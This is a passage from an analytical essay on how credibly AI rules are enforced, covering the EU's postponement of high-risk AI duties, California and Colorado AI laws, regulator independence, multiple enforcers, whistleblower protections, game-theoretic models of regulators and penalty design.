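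Franchino (2023), in *International oversight of fiscal discipline*, studied all EU countries from 1994 to 2019. Finance ministers found an excessive deficit 52 times in those years and never imposed a sanction. Yet a government that was under the EU's excessive deficit procedure while it drafted its budget reduced its deficit by about 0.56% of economic output. Franchino attributes this to criticism at home and pressure from other finance ministers.

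So a procedure can change behaviour even after everyone has seen its sanctions fail. An AI regulator that developers no longer expected to fine them might still influence them by opening public investigations. But a government under the procedure has to answer to voters and to the other governments that share its currency, whereas a developer's customers may watch less closely and its competitors might be pleased if it relaxed its compliance.

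### The EU postpones its rules for high-risk AI

In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

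The regulation gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for checking products. Keeping the original date would also have raised companies' costs too much, according to its preamble. On this account, firms could not yet follow the rule properly, so even a tough legislature might well have postponed it.

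On a less charitable reading, public bodies missed their own deadlines and then used the result to excuse companies from theirs. Member states were responsible for setting up their authorities, and the EU had chosen a timetable that depended on unfinished standards. The Omnibus also softened a duty unrelated to the missing standards. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI; they only have to take measures that support staff learning. The official reason is that the original duty did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The change could be a correction or a concession to pressure.

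The way a delay is set can affect whether another follows. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to when the standards were ready, but the final law has fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The proposal would have given companies a reason to hope that the standards stayed unfinished. With fixed dates, lawmakers would have to pass another law in public to grant more time. But those dates may arrive before the standards are ready.

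Firms would learn much more from a second delay than from the first. A tough authority would use the extra 16 months to get the standards finished, so it should rarely need more time. Suppose there is a 30% probability that a tough EU would postpone the rules again, and an 80% probability that a soft one would. If the EU did postpone them again, firms' estimate of the probability that it is tough would fall from 27% to 12%.

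The Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, even though lawmakers were already changing the Act's timetable and could have moved it. For frontier developers, this is at least as important as what the Omnibus changed. If a tough legislature would keep the date 95% of the time and a soft one 70%, a firm's belief that the legislature is tough would rise from 27% to 33%, slightly above its original level.

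The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more to enforce. The Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, including the chatbots of several frontier developers. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can carry out inspections and impose fines and periodic penalties. If a national authority asks it to act against one of them, the Office should announce within four months whether it will and explain any refusal, which makes it harder to ignore a violation without public notice.

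These extra tasks could weaken enforcement if the office's small staff does not grow with them. The preamble calls on the Commission to provide enough money and permanent experts, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These new bans suggest that the legislature was not simply giving in to industry.

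Companies may still have treated the delay as a general pause. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned against this, which suggests that lawyers expected some companies to make the mistake, but it doesn't show how many did. The timing did reward companies that waited. The EU's institutions agreed on the delay in May 2026 and published the final text on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. By then, a company that had prepared for that deadline had already paid for most of the work.

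### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier safety bill, Senate Bill 1047, on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before signing SB 53. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire independent auditors every year. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

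Newsom presented his veto as a rejection of a badly designed rule. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Yet the bill's replacement, SB 53, also applies only to very large models, and it dropped the shutdown duty, the audits and the larger penalties.

This looks more like weakening than correction, but Newsom could have wanted effective rules and concluded that California should first find out what developers were doing. After the veto, he asked academic experts for advice, and their 2025 report strongly emphasized transparency, which is also the main idea of SB 53. That would explain the missing shutdown duty better than it explains the low fine.

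Lawmakers kept reducing penalties after the veto, lowering the maximums in the draft of SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act. Developers can reasonably infer that it is worth arguing against a penalty while lawmakers are still working on it.

Firms should be more careful about what they infer about enforcement from a veto or a weakened law. California's governor and legislature decide how strict a law is, but the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, decides whether to sue. His suit against OpenAI showed that a developer would have been wrong to take the veto as a sign that California would leave it alone.

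### Colorado replaces its AI law before it starts

A series of concessions changed Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the first broad state law on AI in the United States. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the Act covered decisions about things such as jobs, housing and health care, not catastrophic risks from frontier models.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Lawmakers failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to move the date to June 2026. A working group that included the Attorney General's office then looked for a compromise.

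On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 Act will therefore never apply (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). However, it requires the state to write detailed regulations, which was previously optional.

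Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act for mixed reasons. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the Act faced heavy criticism from industry and a challenge in federal court. Enterprise DNA reports that Elon Musk's company xAI brought the challenge, that the US Department of Justice joined the case, and that a judge suspended enforcement in April. Even a tough legislature might replace a law it expected to lose in court. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the new version passed with broad support from both parties, so lawmakers who had wanted a strict law may have accepted it as a workable one.

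Companies that waited did better than companies that prepared. A company that built an impact-assessment programme in 2025 to meet the February 2026 deadline spent money on a duty that the state first postponed and then abolished, while a competitor that did nothing saved the money and broke no law. The company that prepared may still find the work useful, for instance in meeting the EU's rules.

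Companies could have anticipated much of this. When a governor asks for changes to a law while signing it, a company has good reason to put the chance of a delay above 60%, the point at which waiting became the better choice in the earlier example. Polis may have meant only to correct the Act's faults, but companies could tell from his request that its duties were still open to negotiation. The replacement law will have to go several years without another change before companies find that preparing on time, rather than waiting, saved money.

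## Who should hold the power to enforce

A government that expects to be tempted to forgive violations can give enforcement decisions to someone who will be less tempted. This kind of delegation is a commitment device because it makes backing down harder. The best-known argument for it comes from monetary policy. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that a country can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the country does. Unions and companies expect such a banker to keep prices stable, so they settle for smaller wage and price rises, and inflation stays low.

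In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff describes a legislature that sincerely wants more inflation once wages are set and complains that the central banker keeps interest rates too high. It reappoints the banker anyway, because a more obliging one would raise the inflation that people expect next year. But a banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to a war or another large shock, so Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight.

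To apply this to enforcement, suppose punishing a violation leaves the government between 0 and 60 points worse off, with every value equally likely. An official who shares the government's view never punishes. A stricter official places extra value on punishing and does so whenever the loss is smaller than that value. Developers again gain 10 by violating and lose 30 if punished, so they comply if the chance of punishment is above one third. Out of 100 developers, 10 break the rules by mistake whatever the official does, and each violation causes 40 points of harm.

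| Extra value the official puts on punishing | Violations punished | Number of violations | Harm from violations | Losses from punishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 24 | 40% | 10 | 400 | 48 | 448 |
| 60 | 100% | 10 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

The official in the second row punishes often enough to deter every deliberate violation but spares developers when punishment would do serious damage. The official in the last row deters no more violations than that, and also withdraws models that hospitals depend on.

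A government may not need an unusually strict official. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, in a simple version of the model, an ordinary central banker with a suitably low inflation target does better than the strict one Rogoff proposed, because employment varies less. The target is the best inflation rate minus the amount by which the banker would otherwise overshoot. By analogy, a legislature that wants decisions within six months but expects officials to run two months late could set a four-month deadline.

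Both arrangements assume that the government will leave the official alone. Rogoff takes seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil" because the government would overrule it in any important disagreement. He replies that overruling takes time, because people who benefit from the bank's decision can delay the legislature. Even a short delay helps if firms must decide in the meantime. An AI developer planning a launch in March cares more about whether the government can remove the head of the regulator by then than whether it can do so in two years.

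### The record of independent central banks

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 industrial countries. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control made little difference to growth or unemployment, or to how much they varied. Rogoff's model predicts that a strict central banker makes employment less stable, so this result is encouraging for delegation.

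A comparison of 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Voters who hate inflation, as many Germans did after the hyperinflation of the 1920s, may create an independent bank and also punish any government that lets prices rise. Later research is divided. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and inflation* lists several studies that found an effect, and others that found none or found one only in developed countries. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) combined 59 studies and concluded that journals had favoured positive results, but that an effect remained after correcting for this. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found that independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. A new AI agency might therefore need years before its independence changed what developers expect.

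An agency can also be independent in law but not in practice. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* points to case studies from many countries in which governments dismissed central bank governors before their terms ended and gained influence over monetary policy.

Central banks have two advantages that an AI regulator would lack. They can change interest rates on their own authority, while a regulator needs evidence that will satisfy a court. And everyone can see the inflation rate every month, whereas no published figure shows how many required tests developers skipped.

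### Courts and legislatures behind the regulator

The argument for delegation spread from central banks to other regulators. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, reports that Europe had only a few independent regulatory agencies in the early 1980s and many by the end of the century. Governments created them partly to make their commitments credible when they privatised telephone and electricity companies, and partly to protect their policies from later governments.

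In industries such as telephones, the government's commitment was mainly an assurance to firms that it would keep its promises on prices. A telephone company cannot take away cables it has buried, so a government can gain by forcing it to charge less than it was promised. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, studied how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom dealt with this problem. They found that very different regulatory procedures can work, provided something restrains officials from acting arbitrarily. That restraint has to come from outside the regulator, for example from courts that will rule against the government or from a legislature that cannot easily rewrite the law.

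A British government with a majority in Parliament can change a statute quickly, so a statute alone gives investors little assurance. According to *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994), British regulation was credible because the courts had a tradition of upholding contracts, and the commitment survived changes of officials and ministers.

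The same institutions can strengthen or weaken a regulator's threats. A slow-moving legislature makes it harder for ministers to overrule a regulator that has fined a powerful company. Courts that protect companies from arbitrary treatment make the regulator's assurances believable, but they also let a guilty company contest a fine for years.

Courts can also take away a regulator's independence. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, without cause. The administration had told her only that her service was "inconsistent with" its priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. It makes an exception for governors of the Federal Reserve, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court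 backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies* (2026). The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic now depends on commissioners whom the president can dismiss without cause, and Congress could probably not give a new AI agency more protection than the FTC has.

### Five possible enforcers

| Enforcer | Doubt it reduces | Doubt it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Political executive, such as the European Commission | Whether it has the powers and lawyers to take on a large company | Whether trade or industrial policy will come first |
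| Independent agency | Whether politicians will stop a case | Whether anyone can correct an agency that is lazy or captured |
| Elected attorney general | Whether the enforcer gains from winning | Whether cases without public appeal will be brought |
| Courts hearing private suits | Whether an official's reluctance can end a case | Whether complying protects a company from being sued |
| Licensed private auditors | Whether anyone has the skills to check | Whether auditors will please the companies that pay them |

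The Commission, which houses the AI Office, also negotiates the EU's trade agreements and helps pay for large AI computing centres. If it wants European companies to adopt AI quickly, it has reasons to avoid withdrawing a popular model. Its members take major decisions together, which allowed a trade commissioner to hold up a competition fine on Google in September 2025. But the Commission can act across the whole EU market, and a small agency might not have dared to fine Google at all.

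An independent agency would not have to weigh a fine against car tariffs. But it would still depend on developers for information, and its staff might hope to work for them later. Both could lead to what economists call capture, where a regulator serves the industry it is meant to supervise. Voters can replace a government that neglects safety, but they cannot replace an agency head serving a seven-year term, so the legislature would have to require public reports and let courts review the agency's refusals to act.

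California's voters elect their Attorney General separately from the governor, so the governor cannot dismiss the Attorney General for suing a company the governor likes. An elected enforcer may act quickly when the public is alarmed, as Attorney General Bonta did against OpenAI, but may neglect technical violations or settle early to announce a victory before an election.

When people can sue companies themselves, enforcement doesn't depend on officials deciding to act. Illinois' biometric privacy law of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million in one such case. Companies had reason to fear the Illinois law much sooner than a similar law in Texas that only the state's Attorney General can enforce. The Attorney General's office brought its first case under the Texas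 law in 2022, more than a decade after the law took effect, and obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024.

Illinois also shows that private suits can expose firms to excessive damages. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which used fingerprints to identify employees, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The following year, the legislature limited damages to one award per person. Private suits are also harder to apply to frontier AI, because a skipped safety test may injure nobody who could sue. A law could let any citizen bring a case, but developers that had done the test might then have to defend themselves in court repeatedly.

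Private auditors could work alongside any of the other four. They can pay the salaries that AI specialists command, and several can compete to develop better tests. An auditor hired by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so how governments license and pay auditors matters as much as the auditors' skills.

### Supervisors who care about the local economy

A good way to compare enforcers is to have two of them apply the same rules to the same companies. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found such a case in American banking. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Because the turns follow a set schedule, federal supervisors do not systematically arrive when a bank is in worse shape.

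After each examination, the supervisors rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did between 1996 and 2010. State supervisors also reversed some of the federal downgrades. Federal and state ratings differed most on a bank's management, the rating that leaves the most room for judgement. Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit under federal supervision, so the ratings seem to have changed what banks did.

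State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and this explained more of the gap than any other factor. Limited money and staff also contributed. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to fail later if state supervisors had rated it much more favorably than federal supervisors had. This suggests that leniency was not just helping sound banks survive a bad year. These links are weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings, because a poor local economy can cause both leniency and failures. The rotation also covered mostly small banks that were in fairly good health when it began. State regulators objected to some of the data. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that they also objected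 because two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison.

California's Attorney General could face similar pressure because several frontier developers are based in the state. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* cites a forecast that AI will add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. New York has less to lose if a Californian company has to delay a model.

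Critics of Ireland's data-protection authority make much the same argument. Under the EU's privacy law, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok that country is Ireland, which gets many jobs and much of its tax revenue from such companies. Other national authorities can object to Ireland's draft decisions. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides.

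| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook advertising, January 2023 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook data transfers, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The Board raised the fine in each case. Ireland has nevertheless imposed some of the largest privacy fines in the EU, and it argued in the last case that an order to stop the transfers was enough. Its draft decisions could reflect leniency toward companies based there or an honest disagreement about what is proportionate. The last decision came almost ten years after the Austrian activist Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's transfers, although court cases took up much of that time.

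The AI Act avoids this dependence on one host country by giving the Commission sole power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. As a result, no second authority can object if the Commission proposes a low fine.

### When several enforcers can act

When there are several enforcers, a developer has to worry about the least forgiving one. Suppose each enforcer decides independently and would punish 30% of violators and, wrongly, 5% of compliant developers. A developer gains 10 by violating the rules and pays a single penalty of 30 if one or more enforcers punish it.

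| Number of enforcers | Chance of punishment for a violator | Chance for a compliant developer | Added expected penalty from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 66% | 14% | 15.4 |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 17.1 |
| 25 | Almost 100% | 72% | 8.3 |

One enforcer does not deter the developer, but three do. With 25, a developer that complies is still so likely to be punished by at least one of them that it again does better by violating. This is a reason for a coalition of states to agree on what counts as compliance, even if each state can sue.

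Enforcers take each other into account, and each may leave an expensive case to the others. If three enforcers each cut their chance of acting from 30% to 10%, a violator faces only a 27% chance of punishment, less than the 30% it would face from a single enforcer that knows it is alone. Washington Mutual's collapse in 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, followed a dispute between two federal agencies. Agarwal and colleagues recount that a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on the resulting delay in corrective action.

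It also matters whether one enforcer can undo another's work. Before the rotation in American banking began, federal and state supervisors both examined a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient once they took turns, because the stricter supervisor was absent half the time. Forgiveness is harder when a state can file its own suit, and easier when it can only take its turn or can reverse what a stricter authority did.

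One level of government may try to stop another from enforcing its rules. San Francisco Public Press reports that a December 2025 executive order tells the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. A developer facing a state lawsuit can therefore hope that the federal government will help it.

### What whistleblowers add

An official can quietly ignore a violation only if few people know about it. An employee's report makes this harder because the official can no longer plausibly claim ignorance and the employee will notice if nothing happens.

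The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, such as a developer ignoring its own safety framework or failing to report an incident. If a danger breaks no law, only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report it, and the danger must meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. Contractors are not protected in either case, although developers often hire them to test models.

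Early drafts of the law covered contractors and board members too. According to San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers narrowed the protection in early September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets if too many people qualified. US laws on aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and cover any safety hazard.

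The penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI considers far too little to deter a large developer. A whistleblower who is fired can also sue for damages. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff, give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the company's response, and inform the board every quarter.

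These rules do more to help officials detect violations than to stop them from choosing not to enforce. An employee can report to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority, so if one office ignores the report, the other can still act on it. But the Attorney General has no duty to sue over violations and no clear mandate to act on dangers that break no law. The federal False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the US government, lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf, continue the case if the government declines to join, and keep up to 30% of what the court awards. A similar provision in an AI law would let someone who knows that a firm skipped a test bring the case themselves.

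### Models of regulators who learn

Researchers have used evolutionary game theory to study what happens when regulators also act in their own interests. In these models, as in Han and colleagues' model of a race between developers, players copy whoever is doing better, and the researchers work out which behaviour spreads. The results depend on assumed payoffs, and nobody has yet tested them on real AI regulators.

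Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system. Developers decide whether to pay for safety. Regulators decide whether to pay for the ability to catch unsafe developers, and they receive funding whenever users adopt AI. Let x be the share of users who adopt, y the share of developers who comply, c the cost of being able to enforce and v the extra cost of punishing someone. A regulator that enforces does better than one that does not by

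−c − x(1 − y)v

This is always negative, so enforcement dies out. As in the two-move game, raising the fine has no effect, because its size does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the government pays regulators a reward r for each unsafe developer they catch. The difference becomes

−c + x(1 − y)(r − v)

In one simulation, enforcement costs a regulator 0.5 (c), and catching an unsafe developer brings a net reward of 1.5 (r − v). If everyone uses AI, regulators therefore gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once enforcement has made most developers safe, regulators catch too few violations to justify the cost, so they stop enforcing. Developers then cut corners, enforcement becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

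Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, found a worse result for licensed private regulators. Their model is based on Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a private regulator to check compliance. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests, which cost 1 and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time. Poor tests catch no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding whether to be safe.

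Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it finds that the regulator missed a violation. The table shows what regulators earn when the payment is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, poor tests | Vigilant payment, good tests | Vigilant payment, poor tests |
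|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if tests are good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, poor tests always earn the regulator more than good ones. Raising the bounty to 3 would make good tests profitable while companies were unsafe, with a profit of 0.8. But companies would notice the good tests and behave safely, and the regulator would then catch nobody and lose 1. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for deterring companies, so good tests earn more in the last row. However, if companies were safe whatever happened, regulators could save money on tests and still be paid. In the simulations, some regulators do become complacent, and unsafe behaviour returns for a time.

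A public agency can end up being rewarded for imposing fines, as if it were paid a bounty, without anyone intending it. If a parliament judged the AI Office by the number of fines it imposed, the office would seem to have failed in a year when every developer complied, and it might lose the evaluators who had made them comply.

Under the vigilant payment, the government can take money back from a regulator that missed a violation only if it finds the violation itself, so it still needs skilled evaluators of its own. Bova and colleagues also warn of collusion and capture, and expect companies to pay more to regulators that will judge them favourably.

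Bova and colleagues also compared private regulators with a government that enforces directly and is equally good at detection. Direct enforcement deterred all unsafe behaviour where society would want safety, while the private market left some. But the government also slowed companies down where the risks were low, so the private market looked better on balance. That conclusion comes from a basic model in which only the company suffers from a disaster. When they added large harms to outsiders, excessive regulation stopped being an important concern, which weakens the case against direct enforcement of rules on catastrophic risks.

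Users can also discipline regulators. In another version of the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users know each regulator's reputation and refuse to adopt AI that a lax one oversees. A lax regulator then loses its funding, which is worth 4 in the simulations. When enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator gains 3.5 by continuing to enforce even if every developer complies, and the cycle stops. When enforcement costs 5, the regulator would lose 1 by continuing, so it stops enforcing. Pressure from users therefore fails when testing costs the regulator more than the funding it would lose.

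The AI Office does not lose funding when customers lose confidence in it, so this pressure would have to reach it through politicians. Users also have to find out which regulators are lax. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds to the model journalists and other commentators, who can investigate developers and so provide a "soft" form of regulation. In practice, a hospital or bank that buys AI is better placed than an individual user to read such investigations. It could require in its contract that a regulator has checked the developer's safety tests.

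## Penalties and procedures that are likely to be used

Even an enforcer with good incentives will hesitate to use a sanction that does a lot of damage or takes years to defend in court. Legislators can make enforcement more likely by choosing sanctions that officials find easier to impose, and by writing procedures that keep violators from benefiting when officials fail to act.

### Starting with a warning

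In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. The base is persuasion, which deals with most violations. From there, the sanctions rise through warning letters, fines, criminal charges and suspension of a firm's licence to loss of the licence. The regulator moves up only if the firm does not correct the fault, and moves down once it does.

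An enforcement pyramid, in which sanctions rise from mild to severe, addresses doubts about a regulator's willingness to act. If officials can only withdraw a popular model, they will rarely punish anyone. If they also have several milder sanctions, each step is only a little harder to take than the last. Firms must still believe that the regulator would use the most severe sanction, because they cooperate at the milder stages partly to avoid it.

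The pyramid's main weakness in AI is slow escalation. If each of five steps takes three months, the regulator reaches the top after 15 months, when the model may already be obsolete. A law could limit each step to 30 days and let the regulator skip steps when a violation is deliberate.

Regulators can also watch past violators more closely. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this in 1988 to explain why American plants seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although regulators rarely fined them and the fines were small. In his model, the regulator supervises one group of firms lightly and another closely. A firm caught violating moves to the second group and can return by complying.

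Suppose complying costs a firm $10 million a year, while the expected fine for violating under close supervision is $6 million a year. In a single year, violating is cheaper. But suppose one year of compliance returns the firm to light supervision, where it has a one-in-three chance each year of being caught and sent back to close supervision without a fine. The firm can then violate for three years on average before it has to comply again. This costs an average of $2.5 million a year, compared with $6 million for violating under close supervision, so the firm complies one year in four on average.

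The firm will comply fully only if close supervision is itself costly. If supervision cost the firm more than an extra $30 million a year in delays and paperwork, the firm would do better to comply every year and never enter the second group.

The puzzle may be smaller than Harrington thought. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found in 2006 that Norwegian firms committed many minor violations but few serious ones, which the regulator credibly threatened to punish harshly. Ordinary deterrence theory would predict this pattern.

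*Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, gives the best estimate of what closer supervision achieves. It studies US air pollution rules, under which repeat offenders become "high priority violators" and face more inspections and higher fines. Most plants found this status a burden in itself, apart from the fines. In the paper's simulation, the damage from pollution would rise by 164% if regulators stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines. No regulator has actually made that change.

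Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about water pollution. They found that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at firms that seldom violate rather than at frequent violators. Frequent violators responded more strongly to pressure, but threatening them took far more work. For example, to fine half of all violations, a regulator would have to bring one case against a firm that violates twice in ten years and 20 against a firm that violates 40 times in the same period.

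The two results rest on different assumptions about what limits the regulator. Harrington assumed that imposing fines takes no resources but that the law caps them. In Shimshack and Ward's setting, fines never approached the legal maximum, and the limit was the staff time and political trouble needed to impose them. California's $1 million cap on penalties for frontier developers resembles Harrington's case, so closer scrutiny of past violators could add pressure that the fine lacks. The EU's cap is much higher, which makes its situation more like Shimshack and Ward's. The Commission should therefore be ready to fine a developer with a clean record for its first clear violation, since it would seldom have to do so.

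### Fines that begin on a fixed day

A regulator has less opportunity to forgive a violation if the law sets the response in advance. California has done this for serious water pollution, with a mandatory minimum penalty of $3,000 per violation. A discharge counts as serious if it exceeds the limit by 40% for some pollutants and 20% for others. Less serious violations also incur the penalty if a plant commits four or more within six months. *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) found that plants' own monitoring reports revealed 95% of the recorded violations, so officials can often apply the rule by comparing the reported discharge with the limit.

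The usual objection to automatic fines is that they treat unlike cases alike. Kang and Silveira estimated how much this matters, using a model fitted to California's wastewater treatment plants. With a fixed fine per violation, the state would have to impose 10% more in total penalties to achieve the same compliance as when officials can adjust fines. Applying one penalty schedule to every plant would reduce violations by about 6% on average, but the plants that most threaten water quality would commit more. The estimated loss from rigidity is therefore modest overall, but the increase at those plants suggests using automatic fines for simple duties and leaving officials more freedom with dangerous violations.

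Several proposals before the US Congress include daily penalties for AI developers. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to set enforceable standards for the most advanced AI, according to Schatz's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that it would also create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. The senators tried to force a vote, but as of early October the Senate had not scheduled even a committee vote.

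An earlier bill by Warner would give developers seven days to comply before fines of at least $100,000 a day began, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A House discussion draft would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

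| Proposal | Daily penalty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | At least $1 million | Take part in a federal evaluation programme |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Up to $1 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Warner, July 2026 | At least $100,000 | Give the National Security Agency access 21 days before release |
| Schatz and Warner, September 2026 | Up to $250,000 per violation | Share new models with the government before release |

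A minimum penalty limits how lenient officials can be, whereas a law that sets only a maximum lets them charge as little as one dollar. Even a minimum penalty isn't fully automatic, because an official must first declare a violation. For missed reports, a law could remove this step by starting the penalty automatically on the day after the deadline and letting officials cancel it only in a published decision.

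A charge of $250,000 a day would be more than enough to deter a late incident report, since the report costs little to write. It would do almost nothing to deter the early launch in the example above, which earned the developer $200 million in a month, or about $6.7 million a day. To deter both, a law needs different rates for different duties, or a rate that rises with the developer's turnover.

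### Products that need permission

Under a 1938 American law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped it. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could sell a new drug only after the FDA had approved it.

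Since the 1962 change, a drug stays off the market if an overworked or timid official does nothing, whereas before it would have gone on sale. Requiring approval before release therefore directly addresses the doubt that a regulator will act. The regulator still needs penalties for companies that sell without approval, but this violation is easy to prove, and customers can check whether a product is approved.

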